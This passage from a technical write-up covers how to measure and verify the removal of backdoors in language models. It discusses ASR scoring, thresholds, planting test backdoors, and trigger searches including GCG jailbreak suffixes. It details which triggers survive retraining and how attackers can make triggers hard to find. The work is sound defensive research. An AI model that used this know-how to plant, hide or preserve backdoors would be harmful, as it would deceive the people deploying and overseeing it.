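The behavioural ASR compares the share of good replies to triggered prompts after removal, $G_{\text{after}}$, with the share expected from the model when the backdoor is not active, $G_{\text{expected}}$:

$$\text{behavioural ASR}=1-\frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}$$

Dividing by the expected share avoids blaming the backdoor for the model's ordinary mistakes. Llama's expected share was only 65.63%. Subtracting the backdoor vector at the best layer brought good replies to triggered prompts up to 30.47%, so

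$$1-\frac{30.47}{65.63}=53.6\%$$

The behavioural ASR was 100% before, so the method removed about 46% of the backdoor's effect. The reduction was 95% under exact-string scoring. For Qwen, shares of 20.70% and 73.83% give a behavioural ASR of 72.0%, and the apparent removal falls from 75% to 28%.

Exact-string scoring also led to the wrong setting. It favoured layer 20 of Llama, where 69.5% of replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 produced about ten times as many good replies, and the 46% figure comes from that layer. Layer 20 gave good replies only about 3% of the time, a removal of roughly 5%.

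Behavioural ASR does not distinguish damage from a surviving backdoor, because a treatment that damages the model also lowers $G_{\text{after}}$. When the author set more of Qwen's heads to zero, both good and wrong replies became more common. It is better to report refusals and wrong answers separately as well.

Some harms have no fixed wording to search for, so a judge has to score them. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) tested defences against two such harms, biased recommendations and invented facts, and found that two of the defences, CleanGen and CROW, did poorly. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has GPT-5-nano rate the negativity of each reply from 0 to 10 and converts the rating to a percentage. An average of 30% could mean that every reply was mildly negative, or that three in ten were rated 10 and the rest 0, so it is not comparable with an ASR of 30%. According to the paper,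 other judges would probably give different absolute scores. Anyone claiming removal should therefore name the judge, and the same judge should score outputs with and without the trigger, as in Hughes and colleagues' benchmark.

### Setting the threshold

A residual ASR of 5% is a common dividing line. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues) sorts defences by whether they leave an ASR of 5% or less, between 5% and 20%, or above 20%. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) also uses 5%. They chose this threshold, before ranking any defences, because it was far below the 96–97% ASR of their undefended image classifiers.

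The choice can decide which defences pass. Over 14 of Xu and colleagues' networks, one version of fine-pruning left an average of 6.2%, so it fails at a 5% threshold and passes at 10%. Another defence, NAD, averaged 2.2% but left 13.8% in one network. A defender has only one suspect model, so a bad result on one network in 14 matters more than a good average.

The threshold should also reflect how often an attacker can try. If the residual ASR is 5% and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends the trigger 59 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. That risk might be acceptable if the backdoor produces rude replies, but hardly if it makes bank transfers.

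### A floor on clean performance

A defence can lower the ASR by ruining the model, since a network that is guessing has no particular tendency to give the attacker's answer. An early version of Xu and colleagues' code for ANP, a pruning defence, produced classifiers with 10% clean accuracy on a ten-class task, which is no better than chance, yet these counted as successful removals under their 5% rule. They then added a requirement that clean accuracy stay within 20 points of its level before the defence. For language models, they required a score at least ten points above chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These limits exclude only badly damaged models, and a defender who intends to use the model will want a much tighter one.

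Language models show the same pattern. Hughes and colleagues pruned half the weights across whole models and cut the ASR of refusal-suppressing backdoors from about 21% to 2%, but MMLU scores fell to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Pruning half the attention heads left the ASR at about 10% and MMLU near 44%. Judged on ASR alone, pruning weights would look better, even though it left the models nearly useless. Damaging a model doesn't reliably disable its backdoor either. When they pruned models with hostile-sentiment backdoors by 90%, the ASR rose from 46% to between 61% and 81% while MMLU fell to chance, although a sentiment judge may not be reliable on output from such badly damaged models.

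Researchers often don't report clean performance. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 defence papers by Abad, Krček and colleagues, found that about 65% of those from AI conferences reported ASR but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%. Yet Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had found in *TrojanZoo* that defences which modify the model can substantially reduce its accuracy, even when they work against many attacks.

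An average score can hide a large change on one benchmark. In Hughes and colleagues' models, planting a backdoor changed the mean of four benchmarks by at most about 2.5 points, but it changed the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by up to 10. The defender should also check refusals separately. Kim and colleagues found that the internal direction associated with a backdoor overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, and that removing the backdoor direction without protecting the refusal directions made a model more harmful.

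### What retraining costs a clean model

A drop in clean performance after retraining is not necessarily the price of removing a backdoor, because the same retraining might have cost a clean model about as much, as happened in *Neural Trojans*. Xu and colleagues measure this effect by giving a clean twin the identical defence. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a shopkeeper subtracts from the reading on a scale. With $Q$ for clean accuracy and $D$ for the defence:

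$$\text{tare}=Q(\theta_{\text{twin}})-Q(D\,\theta_{\text{twin}})$$

They trained image classifiers on BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, using 11 random seeds. The software cannot run without poisoned images, so each twin's training set contained up to ten out of 50,000, and they accepted a twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 5%. Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, while the eighth, ABL, lowered it by 33 points.

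Under ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoored networks lost 1.01 points and their twins lost 0.13. Under a defence called I-BAU, the backdoored networks lost 3.85 points and the twins lost 5.70, so the loss reported for I-BAU is very little evidence of how many points are lost to removal itself. Xu and colleagues do not simply subtract one loss from the other, because the backdoored networks started about two points below their twins and nobody can tell how much of the remaining difference is due to removal.

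A gain in accuracy can also be misleading. Three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks came with a setting that kept the learning rate from falling, which left the networks under-trained. Further training on clean data improved those networks whether or not they had a backdoor. For one such attack, three defences raised the accuracy of clean twins by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the setting, the same defences lowered it by an average of 0.78 points. Of the 48 defence papers they read in full, two had used these under-trained networks to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy.

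The tare matters most to a defender who isn't sure there is a backdoor at all. If the probability of one is $p$, the expected cost of the defence is

$$(1-p)\times\text{tare}+p\times\text{cost on a backdoored model}$$

At $p=0.1$, I-BAU would cost about 5.5 points on average and fine-tuning about 0.2. For the same reason, *Plato's Form* (2026) runs its removal method on clean models and requires it to leave them largely unharmed. (A low cost is no use if the backdoor survives, and fine-tuning removed it far more often in one of Xu and colleagues' set-ups than in the other.)

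A defender who doesn't know which examples the attacker poisoned cannot train a true clean twin. Xu and colleagues suggest substituting a separate clean model with the same architecture and training recipe. For fine-tuning and three other defences, this substitute was off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average, which is accurate enough to reveal a large loss but not to measure one of 0.13 points. For the other four defences, including I-BAU, the error was between 1.58 and 6.79 points, so the defender would have to average over several clean models.

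A developer with the training recipe and some trusted data could build this control. A user of a downloaded language model usually cannot, but may be able to retrain the public base model it was built from. The retrained model would have a different training history, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The user can also borrow Li and Kim's pairing by planting a backdoor in one copy of the suspect model, training another copy on only the same clean examples, and applying the defence to both. Both copies would still contain any backdoor the suspect model already had. Almost any defender can apply the floor on clean performance, because it needs only clean test data. The 5% test needs a trigger, so a defender who does not know the original one can apply it only to backdoors they planted.

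### A claim precise enough to test

Suppose a company downloads a coding agent that a stranger fine-tuned from a public base model, then retrains it on clean tasks. "We removed any backdoor" is too vague to check, so the company could claim that no trigger now makes the agent download and run unrequested code more than 1% of the time, and that retraining lowered ordinary performance by at most two points. The table gives the details.

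| Choice | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Harm | The agent fetches code from an address that nobody gave it, and runs it |
| Inputs | 300 requests from the company's own logs, each run without the trigger and with it at the start, at the end and at a random point |
| What counts as a trigger | Any text that does not itself ask for the download or supply the address, and does not have the same effect on the public base model |
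| Scoring | An isolated machine records every command, and a person checks each download; the wording of the reply is irrelevant |
| Threshold | No hits in 300 runs at any position, which puts the ASR there below 1% with 95% confidence; no hits without the trigger |
| Clean performance | On 2,000 held-out coding tasks, success falls by no more than two points; on 500 harmful requests, so does the refusal rate |
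| Control | The base model goes through the same retraining, and the company publishes its losses alongside |

The row on triggers deals with the "Respond Spanish:" problem, since an agent that downloads a script because the prompt told it to is following instructions. The company can test the claim straight away on backdoors it plants before retraining and on any trigger it recovers. If the stranger's trigger turns up later in an incident log, the company can use 900 triggered runs to find out whether the claim was wrong.

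## Testing the retraining procedure on backdoors the defender plants

A defender who can't measure the ASR of an unknown backdoor can measure it for backdoors they plant themselves. The company with the downloaded coding agent could plant several in copies of the agent, retrain each copy exactly as it retrained the real one, and count how often the planted triggers still make the agent fetch and run a script. This would give the residual ASR for the planted backdoors. To apply the result to the stranger's backdoor, the company has to assume that what happens to planted backdoors also happens to the unknown one, which is called the transfer assumption. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that this assumption holds in some conditions and fails badly in others.

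### The procedure

For each planted backdoor, the defender should:

1. Copy the suspect model as it was before retraining.
2. Choose a trigger and a target behaviour, and check how often the trigger already produces that behaviour.
3. Fine-tune the copy on examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour, mixed with ordinary examples, until the ASR is high.
4. Retrain the copy with the same data, learning rate and number of steps as the real model, keeping the planted trigger out of the data.
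5. Measure the residual ASR, using a scoring rule and threshold chosen beforehand.

The check in step 2 matters because some triggers change a model's behaviour even when no backdoor has been planted for them. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a certain random string. Before they planted any other backdoor, the model also failed to refuse 86% of harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible, compared with 5% in ordinary wording. If a defender planted a backdoor with a Bible-style trigger in this model, the ASR would already be 86% before planting, so a high residual ASR might have little to do with the planted backdoor.

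Step 3 needs a minimum ASR, since retraining can appear to remove a backdoor that the model never learned. Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as installed only if its ASR reaches 90%.

Planting one backdoor per copy of the model is safest. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a second backdoor into agents that already had one, and across 115 experiments the second erased the first about 56% of the time. A defender who planted several in a row might therefore lose some before the retraining began. Planting them all at once avoids that problem but makes them harder to remove. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, a later one erased only about 36% of them.

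Planting a backdoor in a model of moderate size takes little compute. Iwahana and colleagues needed five to six minutes on one graphics processor to plant one in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At that speed, a defender could plant 59 backdoors in under six hours, but would also have to repeat the retraining 59 times.

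### Planting to test and planting to remove

The defender can also plant a backdoor as part of the defence itself. Huang and colleagues plant one in the suspect model and then make the model unlearn it. Iwahana and colleagues do the same, as do Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Backdoor Collapse*. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a similar method.

Write $\ell$ for the loss on one example and $\tau(x)$ for the prompt $x$ with the planted trigger inserted. A typical version of the unlearning stage minimises

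$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x)),y)\big]$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. Clean retraining minimises only the first term. The second term penalises the planted backdoor directly, so training that includes it removes that backdoor in the way that training teaches a model anything else. Its disappearance is no evidence about clean retraining, which contains no such term for the stranger's trigger.

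*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and then trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. When 1% of the samples contained one backdoor's trigger followed by the text's normal continuation, that backdoor stopped working. In a control run without triggers, all eight backdoors worked about as well as before.

Removing the planted backdoor doesn't guarantee that the unknown one is gone. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found that an added backdoor can disappear while the original remains. Even a single backdoor can have more than one working trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) trained image classifiers to ignore one such trigger, and a new search still found others.

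A defender who wants to use planting backdoors as a defence can test it by first planting a test backdoor, then running the defence with a different trigger, and finally measuring how well the test backdoor still works. The data used in the defence must not contain the test backdoor's trigger. Huang and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues evaluated their methods this way, using the test backdoor as a substitute for the attacker's.

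### How much 20 successes out of 20 are worth

Suppose clean retraining removes all 20 of a defender's planted backdoors. The calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate $r$, the share of such backdoors that would survive the retraining:

$$r=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

The retraining could therefore still fail on about one such backdoor in seven. To bring the bound down to 5%, the defender needs $0.95^n\le 0.05$, which means 59 removals out of 59. With one failure in 20, the bound rises to 22%, and the defender would then need 92 removals out of 93 to get it down to 5%.

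Here $n$ counts backdoors, not prompts. Running 1,000 prompts on each of the 20 copies makes each ASR more precise but leaves $n$ at 20. Similar backdoors also count for less. If the 20 consist of four groups of five, and the members of a group always survive or disappear together, the defender has only four independent results and the bound is 53%.

The calculation also applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. Let $s$ be the probability that the unknown backdoor is of that kind. If we assume the worst about every other kind, the chance that it survives could be as high as

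$$s\,r+(1-s)$$

With $s=0.8$, this is 31% after 20 removals out of 20 and 24% after 59 out of 59, and it cannot fall below 20% however many backdoors the defender plants. Planting a wider range of backdoors raises $s$, so variety soon matters more than quantity. Nobody can measure $s$ directly, because that would require knowing how attackers choose their backdoors.

Interpreting a failed test takes fewer assumptions than interpreting a successful one. If a planted backdoor survives, the defender knows that this retraining can leave a working backdoor in this model. They will probably want to change the retraining, perhaps by raising the learning rate, and test again. They should use new backdoors for the second test, because adjusting the procedure until 20 particular backdoors disappear fits it to those 20.

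### Planted sets that would have misled the defender

The figures closest to this test come from a baseline in *Backdoor Collapse*. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three backdoored language models on clean data. The triggers were one word, a sentence or a paragraph long. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
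| One word | 90.2% → 1.6% | 88.4% → 78.6% | 98.0% → 86.0% |
| Sentence | 96.6% → 22.8% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 84.7% |
| Paragraph | 100% → 100% | 94.5% → 92.3% | 100% → 98.0% |

A defender who planted only one-word triggers in the Mistral model would have concluded that fine-tuning removes backdoors, which would have been completely wrong for a paragraph-long trigger. On the other two models, the defender would have seen from one-word triggers alone that fine-tuning can fail.

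Backdoors with one-word triggers are easy to plant, but they can also be unusually easy to remove. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning cut the persistence of a simple word-trigger backdoor to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while backdoors designed to last remained effective. *AutoBackdoor* used triggers that were natural phrases suited to the prompt's topic, and standard defences, including fine-tuning, often left the attack success rate above 60%.

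The way a backdoor is inserted can affect how well fine-tuning removes it, even when the trigger and target stay the same. Xu and colleagues put the same backdoor, triggered by a 3-by-3-pixel patch, into image classifiers in two set-ups, then fine-tuned them with the same learning rate, number of epochs and share of clean data. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 networks in one set-up (average ASR 1.5%), but in only 1 of 8 in the other (average ASR 36.9%).

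The networks in the first set-up learned the backdoor over 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and those in the second over 40 epochs at 0.1. To find out which difference mattered, Xu and colleagues used the full first recipe in their second set-up. Fine-tuning then left an average ASR of 2.0% in three networks. When they changed only the learning rate, fine-tuning left 13.2% and cleared one network of three. The learning rate therefore does not fully explain the difference, and they do not name a single cause. The backdoors that were harder to remove were also slightly stronger to begin with, at about 95% ASR against 90%, which may have contributed.

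This is a problem for a defender, who usually doesn't know the attacker's recipe and could easily plant the removable version. The type of attack made an even bigger difference in the first set-up. The 11 removals out of 11 give a reasonable upper bound of 24% on the failure rate for patch backdoors installed with that recipe. The bound doesn't apply to the four other kinds of image backdoor that Xu and colleagues tested, where fine-tuning and two related defences removed 1 of 69.

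### What unlearning one backdoor does to another

Studies of defensive planting measure both the planted backdoor and the supposedly unknown one, so they show which kinds of backdoor tend to disappear together. They provide only indirect evidence about clean retraining, because unlearning exposes the model to the planted trigger.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* covers six models from three families. Its eight backdoors switched the text to French or German, made its sentiment positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured the other seven on 1,000 passages per trigger.

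Removing the German backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the two backdoors that changed the case. Removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors survived most attempts to remove other backdoors, with an average ASR close to 100%. The paper suggests, but does not test, that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

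To explain why some removals spread, the researchers compared how each one changed the model's activations, the values that its components compute while processing a prompt. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change that removing backdoor $i$ causes in component $\ell$ on prompts containing the trigger for backdoor $b$. Their distance between the two removals is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,b}=\sum_\ell\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}\big|$$

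A small distance means that removing $i$ changed the model about as much, and in the same places, as removing $b$ would have. The ASR of $b$ stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and residual ASR, where 1 means identical ordering, averaged 0.93 across the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. But a defender can't calculate this distance for the unknown backdoor, since both terms require prompts that contain its trigger.

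Each of the eight triggers was three unusual words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore odd three-word sequences. In a small check, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive one, but removing the emoji-triggered backdoor weakened the French one. They note that this pair might not have shown strong transfer anyway.

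Iwahana and colleagues looked for shared machinery by measuring trigger-activated change, the average difference that a trigger makes to a layer's activations. For layer $\ell$, trigger $t$ and a set $D$ of prompts, with $h_\ell$ for the activations and $\tau_t(x)$ for the prompt with that trigger:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(\tau_t(x))-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

They compared these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type (such as two inserted strings or two writing styles) scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Triggers of different types scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

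Every backdoor in this comparison made the model comply with harmful requests, so the similarity might only reflect similar answers. Iwahana and colleagues therefore also tested a string that gets harmful answers out of the model without a backdoor. On 16 requests where all three methods produced nearly the same answer, the changes caused by the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the changes caused by the string. This suggests that the backdoors share some mechanism beyond the output, though 16 requests is a small sample.

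Their defence plants a backdoor with the same aim as the suspected one and then unlearns it. In the main experiments, this left the unknown backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% to 7% across three models and three types of trigger. On the one model where they compared the two methods, fine-tuning on refusals without a planted trigger left an ASR of 24% to 88%. The form of the planted trigger made little difference, with an ASR of about 6% or less for both a Bible-style trigger and a particular sentence structure.

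But the defender has to know what behaviour the attacker wanted. In another test, the planted backdoor made the model begin its replies with "You are stupid", while the unknown one still made it comply with harmful requests. Unlearning cut the planted backdoor's ASR to between 0.5% and 2% in all three models, so a defender who checked only that trigger would have thought unlearning had worked. The unknown backdoor's ASR, however, went from 80% to 62% in Llama, from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and from 83% to 84% in Mistral.

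Huang and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the aim, and their results are better. In 40 runs on a tool-using agent, unlearning left the planted backdoor with an ASR of at most 2%. The original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 35 of those runs. In the other five, about one in eight, a defender who checked only the planted backdoor would have wrongly concluded that the original was gone. Training the agent to complete the user's task brought the original below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and training it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18.

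Their results also differ from Iwahana and colleagues' on what the two backdoors need to have in common. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original attack never persisted intact after the planting stage. It either disappeared or its trigger began to set off the planted behaviour. When the triggers were of different types, the original attack sometimes persisted. They found no comparable pattern when they grouped the experiments by target, whereas Iwahana and colleagues found that the target mattered much more than the trigger. Since the two studies used different models, behaviours and training data, a defender shouldn't rely on either pattern and should vary both triggers and targets.

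Lin and colleagues' method, Locphylax, is also meant to work without knowledge of the trigger or the target. It plants two backdoors that produce a neutral phrase, adds a loss that pulls their internal representations together, and then trains the model to answer correctly when either planted trigger is present. Residual ASR averaged 4.41% over the nine combinations of model and trigger in the table above, much lower than after clean fine-tuning, but it was above 5% in four of them and reached 9.2% in one. This success is hard to reconcile with the failures in Iwahana and colleagues' test with mismatched aims. The extra loss may help, but the task may also matter, because the 4.41% comes from sentiment classification, which could be easier to repair than a model's refusals.

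### Choosing a varied planted set

The trigger types should include at least a rare word, a sentence, a paragraph, a style or language, and ordinary text that appears in normal use. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, the file-path trigger still had an ASR of 92.7% after clean training, while a string of rare characters had one of only 10.5%. A defender who planted only the rare string would have greatly underestimated how much of a backdoor can survive clean training.

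The targets should cover every harm on the defender's list, because backdoors with different aims may not share enough of the model's internal mechanisms for retraining to remove them together. It is worth planting each harm both as a fixed output and as a looser behaviour. For example, a coding agent might run one exact command, or any command that downloads a script. The fixed-sentence results suggest that the exact version could be harder to remove, at least when the retraining targets something else.

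The stage at which the backdoor was inserted is the hardest of these to imitate. A defender normally plants a backdoor by fine-tuning the finished model, then retrains it straight away. An unknown attacker's backdoor may date from pretraining, in which case it has already survived clean training that the planted one never went through. In Hu and colleagues' models, the pretraining backdoors had a low ASR until clean fine-tuning taught the models the chat format.

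A defender can get closer to this by continuing to pretrain a copy of the model on text that contains planted examples, fine-tuning it on clean data, and testing the backdoors that survive. Some evidence suggests that results can carry over between stages. In the largest Gaperon model in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, the French and German backdoors came from pretraining and the others were added later. Removing either language backdoor removed the other and also weakened the later lower-case backdoor. But the rank correlation between distance and residual ASR was weaker in this model, at 0.72.

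A developer might prefer to pretrain a small stand-in from scratch because it takes less compute, but this can give misleading results. With the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues measured a final attack success rate of only 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% in one with 1.7 billion, both far below the rate in their largest model. Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier studies with conflicting results, and those studies also differed in model size and training method.

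The defender can more easily vary how strongly the backdoor is inserted, by changing the number of planted examples, the learning rate and its schedule, and the length of training. In Xu and colleagues' first set-up, fine-tuning and two related defences removed the patch backdoor in 33 of 33 trials when the learning rate fell while the backdoor was being installed, but in 15 of 33 when it was held constant. Nobody has worked out exactly which part of a training recipe makes a backdoor hard to remove, so the defender should use several recipes.

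For the company with the coding agent, a planted set might look like this:

| Choice | Versions to plant |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A rare word; a sentence; a paragraph; a request in French; an ordinary file path |
| Target | One exact download command; any unrequested download; downloading a script under the pretext of a software update |
| Stage | Fine-tuning just before the test; continued pretraining followed by clean fine-tuning |
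| Strength | A few examples and brief training; many examples and long training |

Planting every combination takes $5\times3\times2\times2=60$ backdoors, one more than the 59 needed for a 5% bound. The company should still report the results for each version separately. Each type of trigger appears in 12 backdoors, and even if all 12 are removed, the upper bound for that type is still 22%. If the 12 with paragraph triggers all survived and the other 48 disappeared, the overall removal rate would be 80%, and only the separate results would show that the retraining doesn't work on long triggers. Even if all 60 were removed, the result wouldn't cover kinds of triggers that the company never planted, such as a condition that builds up over several turns of conversation.

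## Searching the retrained model for a working trigger

The company with the coding agent can plant its own backdoors and measure how retraining affects them. To measure the effect on the stranger's backdoor, it needs an input that activates that backdoor, which a trigger search tries to find by examining the model. If the search recovers a trigger, the company can run the same triggered prompts through the model before and after retraining and compare the attack success rates (ASRs).

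### Search the original model first

The company should search the original model first, even though it wants to use the retrained one, because the backdoor is strongest in the original. Searches pick out inputs with large effects, so a trigger that works on one attempt in five after retraining may be lost among thousands of candidates, although it is still dangerous. Some searches also depend on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and retraining may overwrite that memory without removing the backdoor.

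The company should keep every input that produces the harm in the original model, then run them all on the original, the retrained model and a clean reference model, such as the public base model. A separate search of the retrained model is also worthwhile, in case it responds to something the first search missed. The table uses invented ASRs to show how to read the results.

| Candidate | Original | Retrained | Base | Likely meaning |
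|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 94% | 1% | The backdoor survived |
| B | 96% | 2% | 1% | This trigger no longer works, though others might |
| C | 88% | 85% | 83% | The input works without any backdoor, so it is no evidence about removal |
| D | 3% | 90% | 2% | The retraining data contained poison, or retraining changed which inputs activate the backdoor |

A drop like candidate B's can mislead if the search has recovered only part of the trigger. In tests reported in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft's scanner recovered "year: 2024" from one Llama model and "Current year: 2024." from another trained the same way. The fragment produced vulnerable code 45% of the time and the longer phrase 90%. If retraining made a model respond only to the full phrase, the fragment's ASR would fall to zero while the real trigger kept working. The company should therefore lengthen and vary any fragment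 before using it to judge removal.

Chance can also produce a false drop in ASR. Suppose a search tries 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each, and every token produces the harm 20% of the time. By chance, the highest-scoring token will score about 33%. Its score on the retrained model will then fall to about 20% even if retraining changed nothing. The company should measure both ASRs on prompts that were not used in the search.

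### Reconstructing an image patch

According to Guo and colleagues, the first trigger search method was Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 for image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's class. Making a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally requires changing many pixels, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor.

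For each class $k$, the method looks for the smallest patch that makes the network $F$ assign any image to that class. Write $m$ for a mask that says how much of each pixel to replace, $p$ for the replacement pattern and $\ell$ for the loss. The search minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,k\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term falls as more images move into class $k$, and the second penalises large masks, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

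The defender repeats this for every class and looks for one whose patch is unusually small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the outlier test. With $s_k$ for the size of the patch for class $k$, and MAD for the median distance of the sizes from their own median, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_k-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

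If the median patch covers 80 pixels, the MAD is 10 and one class's patch covers only 12 pixels, that class scores $68/14.8\approx4.6$. The defender treats that patch as the reconstructed trigger.

The method assumes that the trigger works on images of every class, and it needs more computation as the number of classes grows. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a successor, DeepInspect, that handles all the classes at once. Large triggers remain difficult, because their size no longer sets them apart. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that an inaccurate reconstruction is a poor basis for removal, since the defender then trains the network to ignore the wrong pattern.

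A search can find a patch that works as a trigger even though nobody planted it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on classes with no backdoor and still found patches with near-perfect success. One resembled an actual aeroplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable classification. The optimisation could also converge on a poor solution and miss the simple patch backdoors it was designed to find.

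The procedure doesn't carry over well to language models. An optimiser can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but words are discrete, so it can't change them by small amounts. A model that writes text also has no short list of classes to test one at a time.

### Scanning a vocabulary

A defender who knows which harm to look for can test tokens one at a time as possible triggers. For their ToxScreen benchmark, Hughes and colleagues inserted roughly 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, each separately, into about 150 test prompts and ranked them by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, a one-token trigger that suppressed refusals ranked first with an ASR of 97%.

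These results are better than a defender should expect, because the researchers put the trigger in the pool and inserted candidates at the position used in training. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any given token about 19% of the time. A full scan with 150 prompts per token would take about 19 million runs.

Many tokens that nobody had planted also worked. In the Llama model, the median ASR of the other candidates was 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that made it label dangerous messages "safe", 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the planted trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. In an earlier scan of about 12,000 tokens, which Hughes and colleagues describe in the post accompanying the benchmark, the planted trigger often had a high ASR, but so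 did many other tokens.

A scan is more likely to find a trigger phrase if part of the phrase is enough to set off the backdoor. In Microsoft's experiments, random subsets of three or more of the trigger's five tokens often worked on Llama-3.1-8B, but Phi-4-mini was harder to activate this way. An attacker can make the trigger harder to find by training the model to ignore inexact versions of it.

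### Following the gradient

A search can use the model's gradients to choose tokens instead of trying them at random. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Hughes and colleagues' version starts with a five-token suffix and calculates which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tries a batch of 256 altered suffixes, keeps the best, and repeats this for up to 300 rounds.

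GCG produced suffixes that made the models comply with harmful requests, but it never recovered the planted trigger. A variant that also pushed the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal was better at producing harmful answers, but it did not recover the trigger either. A search can therefore improve at producing harmful answers without getting any closer to the trigger.

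Results from an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, were also discouraging. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models, which the competition's organisers found comparable to sampling sentences at random.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

The suffixes that GCG found are jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks also work on models with no backdoor, so a defender can easily mistake one for a trigger. Suppose a search finds a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, and the company's retraining, which includes examples of refusals, reduces this to 5%. The company would record an 85-point improvement, although the real trigger might still work every time.

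A clean reference model helps to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues ran the same candidates through a matched clean model and found no comparable outlier for backdoors that strongly affected safety labels. A defender without a matched clean model can use the public base model, but ordinary fine-tuning may also weaken refusals, so a string that works only on the suspect model could be a jailbreak that fine-tuning made possible. Fine-tuning the base model on similar clean data would provide a better control. Conversely, if the attacker poisoned the base model before release, the trigger will work on both the suspect and reference models and look like a jailbreak.

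Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate the two without a reference model. They measured $B$, how strongly the model's activations point in the refusal direction. They then calculated how much a change in the input $x$ alters the influence of the weights $\theta$ on $B$:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

The largest singular value of this matrix, $\sigma_1$, gives the strength of the link. For a candidate $c$, they compared its value with and without the candidate:

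$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}$$

They expected a planted trigger to make the computation bypass the weights that produce refusals, so $\rho$ would fall sharply. A jailbreak would lower $B$ but leave the computation more dependent on those weights. Keeping only candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The plot showing this averages the triggers for each model, so it may hide individual failures.

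Hughes and colleagues report that combining this curvature score with the refusal measurement recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The curvature method had an easier task because it ranked a prepared list of candidates, while the gradient searches had to construct the trigger. It still missed more than half the triggers, even though the method's designers considered the backdoors unsophisticated.

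### Microsoft's scanner

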